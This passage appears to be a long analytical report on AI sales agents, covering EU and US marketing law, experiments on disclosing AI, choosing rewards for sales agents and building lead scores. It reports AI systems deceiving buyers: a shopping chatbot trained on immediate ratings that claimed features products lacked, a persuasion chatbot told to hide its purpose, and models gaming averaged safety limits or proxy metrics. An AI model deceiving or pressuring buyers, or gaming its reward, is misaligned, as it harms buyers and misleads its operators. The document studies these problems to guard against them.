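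The directive also sets conditions for advertising that compares the seller with a competitor, such as a ban on denigrating the competitor. But it has no rule against pressure, whereas its consumer counterpart, Directive 2005/29/EC, also forbids aggressive practices such as harassment. The traders' directive does not stop an agent from sending a sixth truthful email after the buyer has clearly said no. Member states can go further, and Germany's unfair competition act bans aggressive practices against businesses too.

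The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives the manager a better remedy for the sixth email. The manager's name, work email address and record of clicks are personal data, although the company's headcount is not. Under Article 21, the manager can object to direct marketing at any time without giving a reason. The seller must then stop using the manager's data for marketing, including profiling, so it can no longer use those clicks in a lead score.

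Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions made by software alone, but only if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A low place on a call list is unlikely to have such an effect.

### The United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is the broadest American rule. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show that a claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable buyer about something that mattered to the choice. It does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive, so a seller cannot defend a false claim by saying that an AI model invented it. Buyers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves, so they depend on the FTC choosing to enforce it.

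The FTC has taken an interest in small firms that buy AI sales tools. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which advertised "conversational AI" as a replacement for human customer service representatives. The company also sold business coaching and licences to resell its services. According to the complaint, Air AI told buyers that they could earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months, and promised refunds that it rarely paid. Some buyers, many of them small business owners, allegedly lost as much as $250,000.

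The complaint, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes, also alleged that buyers had to write answers to every potential question before the AI would work. DLA Piper counted the case as the FTC's twelfth since 2024 over false or exaggerated claims about AI.

The FTC announced the settlement terms on 24 March 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026). The proposed order bars Air AI and its operators from marketing business opportunities and from making false claims when they sell anything. It includes an $18 million judgment, but the operators would pay only $50,000 (less than 0.3%) because they could not afford the full amount, as the FTC explains.

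The case shows that the FTC will treat small businesses as consumers, but it concerns how people sold an AI sales tool, not what the tool said. It also rested partly on narrower rules. One of these, the Telemarketing Sales Rule, may matter more for AI sales calls than the case itself. That rule used to exempt most calls to businesses, but its bans on misrepresentation have covered those calls since 2024.

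California's bot law, in force since July 2019, requires much more proof than Article 50. As enacted, it applies only if the bot's user intends to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication. A bot that poses as a human but describes the product accurately would seem to be lawful. The law also covers only public-facing websites and applications, so it probably doesn't cover private emails.

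The CAN-SPAM Act, the federal statute on commercial email, has no exception for messages between businesses. Sellers do not need consent before they write, but they must give a postal address and honour an opt-out within ten business days. The subject line "Following up on our call" would probably break the Act if there had been no call. The same lie in the body of the email would fall under Section 5. The Act does not require sellers to disclose that AI wrote the message.

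Calls are regulated more strictly. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A seller therefore needs consent before using an AI voice to call the manager's mobile phone, and the manager can claim $500 for each unlawful call. Ordinary office landlines generally lack this protection. The ruling is also less secure since the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that trial courts need not follow the Commission's reading of the Act.

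### Tests of disclosure

Article 50 rests on the idea that people who know they are dealing with AI will judge what it tells them more carefully. The best-known field test of this idea, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu, 2019), predates modern language models. In the experiment, a financial services company telephoned more than 6,200 customers to offer them a loan renewal. Customers were randomly assigned a call from a human or from a voice bot, which disclosed that it was a bot at the start, later or not at all. The study measured conversion, meaning whether the customer took the loan.

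Bots that did not disclose that they were bots sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. Disclosure at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were dealing with a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was the same bot. Later disclosure reduced sales less, but Article 50 has since prohibited this delay in the EU.

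Seven years later, an AI label had no such effect in an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They tested 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a language model that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers chose 60 policies on which chatbots had changed people's opinions in earlier research. They instructed the model to persuade with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

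The first group of participants saw no label. The second group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the chat and a banner throughout it. The third group's card also included the chatbot's actual instructions and a notice that it was there to change their opinion and had orders to hide its purpose. The model received no information about which group it was talking to.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (points out of 100) |
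|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, persuasive intent and instructions | 6.3 |

In the main analysis, which allows for differences between policies, the AI label changed the shift by 0.06 points, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Participants had noticed the label, since 97.8% of those shown it recalled it correctly. The fuller disclosure cut the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies.

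People who saw the instructions silently argued back more and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, but it did not make them angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign behind it and supported stronger penalties against it.

The simplest explanation for the gap between the two studies is that people learned something from the label in 2019 but not in 2026. The customers in Luo and colleagues' study heard a voice that could pass for a person's. In the chatbot experiment, 98–99% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

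The chance to leave also matters, because someone who learns that a bot is calling can hang up, and the sale is lost before the bot has argued for anything. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required participants to complete at least two rounds of chat, and only 5 of the 1,025 who reached a disclosure card quit while it was on the screen. They note that their design cannot measure whether disclosure would make people ignore a real campaign. The outcomes also differ, since taking a loan costs money and moving a slider on tax policy does not. People's opinions of machines may also have changed between 2019 and 2026, but neither experiment tests that.

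This suggests that in business sales, an AI label will matter most where the AI would otherwise pass for a person, as in a cold email signed with a human name. In a website's chat window, where the buyer expects a bot, the label may have very little effect. Both predictions still need testing on business buyers.

Lower sales after disclosure would not prove that it protected buyers. In Luo and colleagues' study, customers heard the same loan offer with or without disclosure, so those who hung up learned nothing about the loan, and some may have turned down a good one. The fuller disclosure in the 2026 experiment has a similar drawback, because it made a chatbot less persuasive even though the chatbot was instructed to use facts. The experiment did not test whether people ended up with more accurate beliefs.

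Disclosing intent may also be less effective for professional buyers. A manager already knows that a sales agent wants a sale, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which disclosure added little when the intent was plain. Disclosing the instructions could still tell the buyer something new. Their card combined the intent, the method and the order to conceal, so it isn't possible to tell which part caused the effect.

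Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require disclosure of the sponsor's name and, for targeted advertisements, the logic of the targeting. They want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because a company could misreport its purpose. None of the rules in the first table requires a seller to show a business buyer the agent's instructions. If one did, the route-planning firm's card might say that the agent earns a reward for each booked meeting and is instructed to mention the installation charge only if the buyer asks, though the firm would probably rewrite that instruction before publishing the card.

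## Choosing what the system is rewarded for

The route-planning firm has to choose what to reward its agent for, such as each booked meeting. This is the first engineering decision, because all the later work goes into increasing that reward. The same model, with the same leads and instructions, will learn to write different emails if the firm rewards signed contracts instead. A team that only compares prompts also has to choose which outcome to compare them on.

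### Six possible rewards

The system can be rewarded for any of five measures from the sales pipeline, or for a sixth that comes from the buyer. Every measure can be raised by at least one tactic that doesn't help the buyer.

| Reward | When the seller knows it | Noise | A bad tactic that raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Within days | Low, as replies are plentiful, though "stop writing to me" may count as one | "Following up on our call", when there was no call |
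| Meeting booked | Within weeks | Moderate, as some buyers never turn up | Asking again after each refusal until the manager gives in |
| Contract signed | After weeks or months | High, as contracts are few and salespeople differ | An invented deadline |
| Revenue net of cancellations | Months after signing, or when the contract ends | Higher still, as a few large customers dominate | Making it hard to cancel |
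| Renewal | After one to three years | High, as prices, rivals and managers change in the meantime | Renewing automatically unless the customer telephones in one particular fortnight |
| The buyer's own later judgment | Once the buyer has used the product | High, as few buyers answer surveys | Surveying only the contented customers |

Engineers have good reasons to prefer the measures at the top of the table, such as replies. Suppose 1,000 leads bring 100 replies and 50 contracts. Chance alone typically moves each count by √(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of leads and p is the reply or contract rate. That is about 9 replies or 7 contracts, which is 9% of the replies but 14% of the contracts, so a real improvement shows up sooner in replies.

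Late rewards also arrive after the system has changed. A seller that retrains its model every month will be using the thirty-seventh version when the first three-year contract comes up for renewal. Delay weakens incentives for people as well. *Incentivizing Calculated Risktaking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) reports an experiment in which strong rewards for good lending made bank loan officers screen applicants more carefully, but deferring the pay reduced the effect.

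### When more sales earn less

Suppose the firm tries two policies on 1,000 leads each. The informative policy produces 50 sales, and 10% of those customers cancel. The high-pressure policy produces 60 sales, and 30% cancel. A kept sale earns the firm £10,000, and a cancelled one costs it £4,000.

Informative: 45 × £10,000 − 5 × £4,000 = £430,000

Pressing: 42 × £10,000 − 18 × £4,000 = £348,000

Conversion, measured here by signed contracts, rises by 20%, while value falls by about 19%. A system would learn to pressure buyers if it were rewarded for contracts, but to inform them if it were rewarded for revenue net of cancellations. In a test of this size, chance could easily produce the ten extra sales, but it is unlikely to explain the rise in cancellations from 5 to 18.

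Rewarding net revenue still leaves some incentive to manipulate customers. A milder version of the manipulative policy that made 60 sales with 20% cancelled would earn £432,000, slightly more than the informative policy, but 12 customers would regret the purchase instead of 5.

Now suppose the contract does not allow cancellation. The unhappy customers pay for all three years, so the pressing policy earns £600,000 and the informative one £500,000. If the software is worth £3,000 more than its price to a contented customer and £8,000 less to an unhappy one, the informative policy leaves the buyers £95,000 better off in total, while the pressing policy leaves them £18,000 worse off. Revenue over the whole contract is exactly what the seller wants to measure, and it favours pressure. Using long-run revenue therefore fixes the proxy for the seller's interests without making it a reliable proxy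 for the buyers' interests.

The seller usually writes the cancellation terms, too. *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models a seller who advises a buyer and knows something about whether the product suits them. With a generous right to cancel, bad advice costs the seller money, so a wary buyer can believe the advice and the seller gains by offering that right. A credulous buyer believes the sales talk anyway and underestimates the chance of wanting to cancel, so the seller profits from strict terms. In the model, a legal minimum right to cancel helps credulous buyers, but competition does not. A firm that switches its reward to net revenue should therefore monitor its cancellation terms, because stricter terms would raise net revenue just as better advice would.

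Only the last reward in the table measures the buyer's interest directly, and its timing still matters. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model played the customer during training. They then tested the chatbots with 200 people, who had to find a product that met a requirement such as 8K resolution.

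| Chatbot's training | Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | Rating once buyers knew whether the product fitted | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked, and these buyers found out because the experimenters told them. A haulier may never learn that March was empty or that rivals charged £500, and so may be satisfied with a bad deal. A useful survey would give customers those facts before asking for their judgment, but few sellers will want to do this.

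### Evidence from sales and marketing

The closest published case from business sales involves people rather than software. In 2005 a large American bank moved about half of the small-business loan officers in one division from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus. The bonus formula weighted the amount lent at 50%, the number of loans at 25% and speed at 25%. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) compares these officers with colleagues who stayed on a salary. The bank's personnel software happened to determine who got the bonus. The assignment was not random, but the two groups had looked alike the year before.

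The officers with a bonus made 31% more loans, and their loans were 15% larger. The bank had hoped they would find new customers, but applications did not increase. The officers approved more of the applications they received, and 17.4% of the loans they approved were larger than the business had requested, compared with about 3.5% for officers without a bonus. Within a year, 5.2% of their loans were in default, compared with 4.2% for the other officers. The bank had planned to extend the scheme to everyone in 2006 but abolished it instead.

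Loan officers approve customers as well as recruiting them, so the extra loans may have come more from lax standards than from persuasion. The study also did not look for manipulation. Its results are still a reason for caution about agents that decide for themselves which leads are a good fit.

In consumer marketing, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, 2026) offered more than a million readers of a European newspaper subscriptions that either renewed automatically or ended by themselves. Automatic renewal benefited the publisher in the short term, but it reduced take-up by 35% and, over 20 months, the total number of subscribers by 23%.

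Early and late results usually agree in online services. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought effects rarely change sign over time. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The experts listed exceptions, including pricing and "hyper monetization" in games, which raises revenue at first and then drives players away. When Facebook sent people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year. Hard selling looks more like these exceptions, and two months covers little of a three-year contract.

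A recent trial of a sales agent found no such split. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested an agent called Javo on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. Its training favoured replies that came just before progress, such as a booking, over replies that came before the customer left. That is an early reward, but the training also included 34,000 examples of limits, such as not making claims that aren't in the catalogue. Revenue per visitor, net of refunds and cancellations, was 10% higher than without an agent, and the cancellation rate was 11.9% with Javo and 12.2% without.

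Without the examples of limits, Javo's score in simulated sales rose from 7.01 to 7.13 out of 10, but its success on a test of following shop policy fell from 73% to 58%. A team that looked only at the sales score would have chosen the worse agent. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and cancellations were counted only until 30 days after the trial ended. Only three of the sites sold to businesses, and those sites measured success by qualified leads.

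### Penalties, constraints and surrogate indices

A seller can correct a reward in three general ways. In the formulas, R is the reward a policy earns, and M is its tactic rate or another measure of harm. Y is a late outcome such as renewal, S is the set of early signals, and X is what the seller knew about the customer beforehand.

| Design | Training aims to | What the seller must measure | How it can go wrong |
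|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Maximise R − λM | Tactics in the training messages, and a price λ for each | The model moves to tactics that the checker misses, or sells enough to outweigh the penalty |
| Constraint | Maximise R while M ≤ τ | The same tactics, and a limit τ | The model uses up the whole allowance, perhaps on the weakest buyers |
| Surrogate index | Maximise the average of E[Y given S and X] | Early signals, and late outcomes for past customers | The model raises the signals without improving the outcome |

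Penalties and constraints can lead to different policies. Suppose policy A makes 50 sales per 1,000 leads and uses no manipulative tactics, B makes 53 with tactics in 2% of messages, and C makes 62 with tactics in 6%. A limit of 2% selects B, but no penalty per percentage point does, because C scores highest if the penalty is less than two sales and A does if it is more. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the general point and add that engineers have to find a suitable λ by trial and error, with a full training run for each trial. A common alternative, the Lagrangian method, starts from the limit and adjusts λ during training, raising it while M is above τ and lowering it when M is below.

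Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits make engineers more accountable, because changing a limit from 2% to 4% visibly relaxes a rule, while halving λ looks like tuning the software. They accept penalties for soft preferences, so the fixed penalty for long ads in Meta's formula is reasonable. For false claims a limit is better, and a seller can defend a limit of zero more easily than a penalty of any size.

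A model can meet a limit on average harm while still giving harmful answers, because very safe answers offset them. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If one answer has a harm score of −10 and another has +5, the average is below zero and the model passes, although the second answer is harmful. In one of their tests, nearly half the answers of a model that met the average limit were unsafe. They prevent this offsetting by counting every score below zero as zero.

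An overall limit on the rate of manipulative messages can hide a much higher rate in one group. If the model sends 1,000 messages, a 2% limit allows 20 manipulative ones. If 50 of the messages go to first-time buyers, all 20 could be among them, a rate of 40% in that group. Separate limits for small firms and first-time buyers would prevent this.

Someone also has to judge the messages. The bank's officers lost their bonus if reviewers found more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory, but defaults still rose. The loans looked as sound on paper as before, so reviewers checking the paperwork had little to find. The judge also should not share the seller's incentive. Cole and colleagues found that officers working under permissive incentives rated the same loans as less risky.

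A surrogate index lets the seller reward the system without waiting for the late outcome, Y. The seller uses data from past customers whose contracts have ended to fit a model that predicts Y from the first 60 days (logins, complaints, late payments), then uses the prediction as the reward for new customers. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method's main assumptions. The sales policy must affect Y only through the early signals, and the link between those signals and Y must be the same for new customers as for past ones.

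An invented deadline can break the first assumption, because the dispatchers log in just as often in the first 60 days and the owner discovers the cheaper rival only two years later. The second assumption failed at the bank, where a default model based on the 2004 loans did not predict defaults among the 2005 loans made by officers on the bonus. The model still worked for loans of ordinary size but failed for the unusually large ones, which the bonus had encouraged. Sigerson and colleagues describe "metric gaming", in which a team sees that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, so it sends everyone a notification every 7 days. A sales agent could similarly inflate logins by sending reminder emails.

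Used with care, a surrogate index can be a better target than short-term revenue. In *Targeting for Long-Term Outcomes* (2020), policies that targeted revenue from the first one to six months did not perform detectably better than the company's existing practice. Estimates of the treatment's effect from the surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue after the first month. Sigerson and colleagues still insist on a few long experiments to check any index.

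A surrogate index makes a late outcome available sooner, but an index of renewals still serves the seller; only an index of buyers' informed judgments would serve the buyer. For long business contracts, it is sensible to use an index of net revenue as the reward and to limit manipulative tactics for each group of buyers. The limits matter most where customers cannot cancel, because the effects of manipulation would not show up early in revenue.

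### Reputation and repeat business

Many sellers would answer that the market already discourages deception, because a company that tricks its customers loses them and other customers hear about it. In their view, honesty is profitable without any constraint in the software.

The example shows roughly how strong that effect has to be. With the contract that does not allow cancellation, pressure earned £100,000 more. If every contented customer renews once for another £10,000 and no unhappy customer renews, the informative policy gets 45 renewals and the pressing one gets 42. Pressure then loses £30,000 at renewal but is still £70,000 ahead. The 13 additional unhappy customers would together have to drive away seven other sales to cancel that lead.

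Misled customers might well warn the seller's next customers if they find out what happened and know those customers, as hauliers in one region probably do. A seller that sends cold emails to strangers in 20 countries has less to fear from such warnings. A bad product also damages a seller's reputation more reliably than a false deadline does, because the customer uses the product every day and may never check the deadline.

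Buyers can also protect themselves before they sign. Most of the newspaper readers foresaw that they would forget to cancel, and many refused the offer. Inderst and Ottaviani find that wary buyers, who probably include most purchasing departments, also protect themselves, but credulous buyers do not.

The bank did correct itself in about a year. It kept all the loans on its own books, so it bore the losses from defaults, and its risk department checked the scheme every month. A software seller with non-cancellable contracts doesn't bear such losses and usually has no such department. Even where reputation matters, what hauliers say about the seller at a trade fair doesn't affect the reward for a model that learns from replies until someone at the company changes how it is rewarded.

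## Building and checking a lead score

The label, the outcome that counts as 1 in the training data, is the closest thing to a reward for a lead score. The seller chooses a label and a time window, assembles the features, fits a model, calibrates it and sets a cut-off. The seller then shows the scores to salespeople and retrains the model as results come in. A score cannot mislead a buyer by itself, but it affects which buyers receive the seller's messages.

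### What a 1 and a 0 stand for

Suppose the route-planning firm labels a lead 1 if it signs a contract within 180 days of arriving and 0 if it doesn't. A lead that arrived last week has had no time to sign, and labeling it 0 would train the model to score new leads low. The firm should therefore train only on leads that are at least 180 days old. A 30-day window would let the firm use more recent leads, but few companies sign a three-year contract within a month, so the model would learn to identify buyers in a hurry.

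Some models predict a step before the purchase. Wang, Azam and colleagues (2023), in *B2B Customer Conversion Prediction*, predict which companies will enter the sales pipeline, but a company can enter it without buying.

A 0 is harder to interpret than a 1 because it may mean only that nobody contacted the lead. Salespeople never contact about 70% of the leads that marketing departments generate, according to earlier studies cited by Sabnis, Chatterjee and colleagues (2012) in *The Sales Lead Black Hole*. This is partly because there are often too many leads to pursue.

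This is the problem of selective labels, where outcomes are informative only for the cases someone chose earlier. If the firm labels uncalled leads as 0, the model learns which leads its salespeople neglect. If the firm drops them, the model learns only about the kind of lead that salespeople already liked. To find out how other kinds of leads respond to a call, the firm has to call some of them.

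Zhang points out that labels for the leads that did get calls mix the buyer's intent with the seller's effort. An earlier system at the same car manufacturer puts some of that effort directly into the training data. In *Rethinking Sales Lead Scoring with LLM-Based Hierarchical Preference Ranking*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model on pairs of leads to rank a sale above a lost lead, a test drive above none, and a long call above a short one, though a call can also be long because the salesperson would not let the customer go. They regard call length as a noisy signal and give it the smallest margin in training.

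### Features that contain the answer

A business seller first has to work out which contacts belong to which company, because the records come from individuals but the customers are companies. Wang and colleagues used software to match misspellings such as "precisiion", then grouped contacts by company name, country, city and account number into 93,568 customer accounts. They calculated 156 features for each account, including how many colleagues took part in the same event, and kept 40.

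Leakage occurs when a feature contains information that would not yet exist when the prediction is made. Some customers in Wang and colleagues' data visited the seller's website for after-sales service, so a model trained on those visits could infer a purchase from a support request that came after it. The researchers therefore removed each customer's activity after the date of conversion. A stricter rule is to fix the date on which the firm would have scored the lead, such as the day after it arrived, and use every field as it stood then. This also excludes anything salespeople entered between the first call and the contract.

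In the most detailed business case, *The relevance of lead prioritization*, González-Flores, Rubiano-Moreno and Sosa-Gómez (2025) built a score for a company that sells software for product design and manufacturing. They took 23,154 records from the company's CRM, covering January 2020 to April 2024, and kept 16,600 after cleaning. The label was "qualified opportunity", a stage in the pipeline rather than a sale. They compared fifteen algorithms, training on a random 70% of the records and testing on the rest.

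Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, was the best algorithm and was right 98.4% of the time. Its AUC, the chance that a random positive lead scores above a random negative one, was 0.989. The abstract lists "source" and "lead status" as important features, while the body lists "Lead Source", "Reason for State" and "Lead Classification" as the top three.

Lead source does not leak the outcome, since the company knows on the first day whether a lead came from a trade fair or a web form. The researchers also describe a status field with the values open, won and lost, and a lead that the company has won has presumably already been a qualified opportunity. Staff would also normally enter a reason for the status after dealing with the lead. The researchers do not specify when staff filled in the status and reason fields, so leakage is likely but not proven.

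The accuracy is suspiciously high. Zhang and colleagues reached an AUC of only 0.816 on their benchmark data, even with transcripts of sales conversations to learn from. The comparison is imperfect, because scoring leads for cars is a different problem from scoring leads for design software.

A random split would not reveal the leak, because the status field is filled in for the test records too. The split by date that Zhang and colleagues use stops a model from learning from later leads, but it would not reveal the leak either. The company would have to rebuild the features as they stood on the first day, or at least remove the status fields, and measure the remaining accuracy. González-Flores and colleagues could not yet report whether the score raised sales, because they had only just connected it to the CRM system and a sale takes about three months.

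### Calibration and the cut-off

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome happens. Of 100 leads with a score of 0.04, about four should sign. Precision among the top K leads is the share of the K highest-ranked leads that convert, where K is usually the number of leads the seller can handle. Suppose three of ten leads will buy and the seller can call three. Precision is 2/3 if the model ranks the buyers first, second and ninth, and 0 if it ranks them fourth, fifth and sixth.

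A model can have good calibration and poor precision, or the reverse. One that gives all ten leads a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to call. Halving every score in a good model would make it poorly calibrated, but its precision would stay the same because the leads would keep their order.

The route-planning firm can call 300 of its 5,000 leads, so its cut-off is the 300th-highest score, which is between 0.03 and 0.04. It needs calibrated scores only when it calculates with them. If a call costs £100, a contract earns £10,000 and nobody signs without a call, any lead with a probability above 0.01 is worth calling. With calibrated scores, the firm could count the leads between 0.01 and the cut-off to decide whether to hire another salesperson.

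Engineers often spoil calibration on purpose, because rare outcomes are hard to learn from. Of the 15,724 accounts with enough activity for Wang and colleagues to use, 2,194 converted, or 14%. They trained and tested on those 2,194 and an equal number of the others, so half of their sample converted. To get back to real probabilities, a seller has to shrink the odds:

real odds = model's odds × 2,194 / 13,530

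A score of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1, becomes a probability of about 0.39. If the reported accuracy of 91% held equally for converters and non-converters, only about 62% of the accounts the model picked from the full set would convert. A model that predicted "no" for every account in that set would be right 86% of the time.

AUC can also understate improvements that matter to a sales team. When Zhang and colleagues added their ranking method, AUC on a larger dataset rose only from 0.749 to 0.758, but precision among the top 0.1% of leads rose from 18.4% to 25.8%.

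### Scores that confirm themselves

A score can pass all these checks and still be wrong about the buyers. Suppose the firm's salespeople believe that large hauliers are better prospects than small ones, and have always called large hauliers five times and small ones once. In fact, in both groups, 10% sign after five calls and 4% after one.

| | Past practice | Random effort |
|---|---|---|
| Large hauliers (1,000) | Five calls each: 100 contracts | 500 get five calls: 50 contracts; 500 get one: 20 |
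| Small hauliers (1,000) | One call each: 40 contracts | 500 get five calls: 50 contracts; 500 get one: 20 |

A model trained on past practice gives large hauliers a score of 0.10 and small ones 0.04. The salespeople see the scores and go on calling large hauliers five times. The next year, 10% of large hauliers and 4% of small ones convert again, so the score is perfectly calibrated, its top-ranked leads convert more often, and retraining changes nothing. Only the random allocation of calls shows that the two groups are equally likely to convert when they get the same number of calls.

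In this example, the experiment loses no sales, because both arrangements take 6,000 calls and bring 140 contracts. If the salespeople had been right about large hauliers, the experiment would have lost the firm some sales. A firm could limit that loss by setting aside 30 of its 300 monthly calls for leads chosen at random, though with so few contracts it might need a year or more to get an answer.

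*To Avoid Wasting Money on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an article by Eric Siegel and Michael Albert for INFORMS, the operations research society, describes a similar problem at a midsize business software company. A student built a lead score, and 25% of the leads in its top 10% converted within three months, compared with 5% of all leads. Siegel and Albert thought the score might be worthless because the sales team may already have been working hardest on those leads. They explained this to the sales manager, who replied that the company was "definitely going to use it".

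Siegel and Albert doubt that a manager could order salespeople to spread their effort at random. Automated outreach partly avoids this problem because an AI agent can email a random sample of low-scoring leads at almost no cost, although an email is a weaker test than five calls.

The best evidence that showing a prediction can help make it true comes from employment offices. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) studied 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. Software predicted how long each person would be unemployed, and caseworkers saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half of the cases. The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment. Instead, they more often arranged a second meeting within a month with people whose predicted unemployment was short, and those people left unemployment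 sooner than similar people whose predictions were hidden.

Arni and Körtner suggest that the caseworkers were avoiding blame, since a supervisor who sees a favourable prediction will wonder why the case is taking so long. A sales manager who can see the scores may put the same pressure on salespeople, who would have to explain losing a lead scored 0.40 but not one scored 0.02.

### SalesLoop, a ranker that learns from its own results

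Zhang's SalesLoop retrains a lead ranker every month on what happened to the leads it ranked. It is meant to close three gaps between good test results and actual sales:

1. Accuracy on old records can rise while sales do not, because of the effort mixed into the labels.
2. A model can be accurate about most leads and still rank the eventual buyers between 11,000th and 20,000th, when specialists can follow up only the top 10,000.
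3. Customers change while the model stays the same. The Chinese New Year promotions alone can shift the number of leads by 40–60%.

The reward for each lead is

R = y × 1/log₂(r + 1) × (1 − τ/30)

where y is 1 if the customer places a firm order within 30 days and 0 if not, r is the rank that the previous model gave the lead, and τ is the number of days until the order. A customer ranked first who orders on day 3 earns the model 0.90. One ranked 1,000th who orders on the same day earns it 0.09, and one who never orders earns it nothing. Training then compares the rewards within each batch of 64 leads and moves the model's scores towards the same relative order. A second term, the ordinary penalty for wrong predictions, keeps the scores roughly calibrated.

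Two features of this reward are worrying, though Zhang did not test for either problem. The rank term gives the largest reward for sales to leads the model had already ranked at the top, which also get the most attention. A sale to someone ranked 9,000th would reveal more about the model's mistakes but is rewarded very little.

The speed term treats a fast order as a sign of strong intent, even when the order results from sales pressure. A customer who orders on day 3 because a salesperson invented a deadline scores 0.90, if ranked first, while one who spends 27 days comparing cars scores 0.10. In a test on old data, removing the speed term lowered precision among the top 10,000 only from 7.56% to 7.41%, so a seller could drop it with little loss.

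The trial ran for 160 days, from December 2025 to June 2026, with 280 sales specialists in two Chinese provinces. Zhang randomly assigned half of them to SalesLoop and half to the same starting model without retraining.

| | Province A | Province B |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in each group | 60 | 80 |
| Orders with SalesLoop | 2,142 | 2,653 |
| Orders with the fixed model | 2,046 | 2,441 |
| Lift | 4.7% | 8.7% |
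| Reported p-value | 0.047 | 0.002 |

The result is fairly convincing for Province B but not for Province A. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such counts by the square root of their sum. That is about 65 orders in Province A, where the observed difference was 96, and 71 in Province B, where it was 212. Zhang's test compares the groups week by week, so it also can't rule out that one group happened to get better specialists, who would sell more every week. SalesLoop trailed the fixed model in Province A for roughly the first 70 days, but its best results came later in both provinces, which fits the idea that feedback helps.

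The trial covered 16.5 million leads, but this figure probably counts the same people many times. Zhang reports that about 1.5% of leads converted, yet the four groups recorded only 9,282 orders, far fewer than 1.5% of 16.5 million. Both groups used a machine-learning ranker, so the lifts measure the value of monthly retraining with this reward, not the value of having a score at all.

SalesLoop was used to sell cars, and Zhang leaves extending it to business sales for future work. The published results also cover nothing after the order, so they don't show whether the additional customers were happy with their cars.

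### Whether scores beat salespeople, and whether salespeople follow them

Before the trial, the carmaker's fixed model found leads that its specialists had not marked as promising. These leads converted at 4.66% within 14 days, compared with 2.05% for the leads the specialists had marked. Some of that difference may come from the specialists' calls to these leads after the model flagged them. In their own 132-day trial, Zhang and colleagues reported 9.5% more conversions than with an older machine-learning ranking.

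Ahola and Luoma (2026), in *On the difficulty of using algorithms to replace managers in decision making*, compared managers' and algorithms' choices of priority customers at a large industrial company. The algorithms worked well technically but did not clearly outperform the managers, whose choices were already effective. Ahola and Luoma add that the benefit of using an algorithm depends on the customer base and on what the company can do for a customer it favours. If every important customer already has an account manager who visits each month, a better ranking changes very little.

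The two findings are compatible because no specialist can know thousands of strangers who asked about a car, while a manager at an industrial supplier may have known the main customers for ten years. The route-planning firm is closer to the carmaker, since it has 5,000 open leads, many of them small hauliers, but it cannot assume it will get the same lift.

A score also has no effect if salespeople ignore it. *Doubting the Machine, Trusting the Human* (2026), a conference paper from Copenhagen Business School, draws on European and US business sales data and a large experiment. Salespeople gave recommendations from humans the benefit of the doubt even when these were less accurate, but trusted those from AI only if they were accurate and explained. Marketers and salespeople also judged leads by different signals, which partly explains why salespeople disregard marketing's suggestions. In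 Sabnis and colleagues' survey of 461 sales representatives at four firms, the more experienced representatives responded less to managers tracking their follow-up and more to the quality of marketing's screening.

In consumer insurance, salespeople did follow a score. *Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services* (Liu, 2024) analysed an experiment with about 11,000 agents in China. All of them could see how customers had responded to advertisements on social media, but only a randomly chosen group saw an AI estimate of each customer's intent to buy. This group concentrated on the high-scoring customers and sold 14% more, measured by premiums. The effect was stronger for less educated, less experienced and weaker sellers.

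They also gathered less information about customers' risks and brought in riskier customers. The insurer bears that cost rather than the buyer, so this is not evidence of manipulation. But it suggests that a score for intent can lead salespeople to neglect other checks. A salesperson who knows that the logistics company is keen may spend less time checking whether the software works with its older vehicle trackers.

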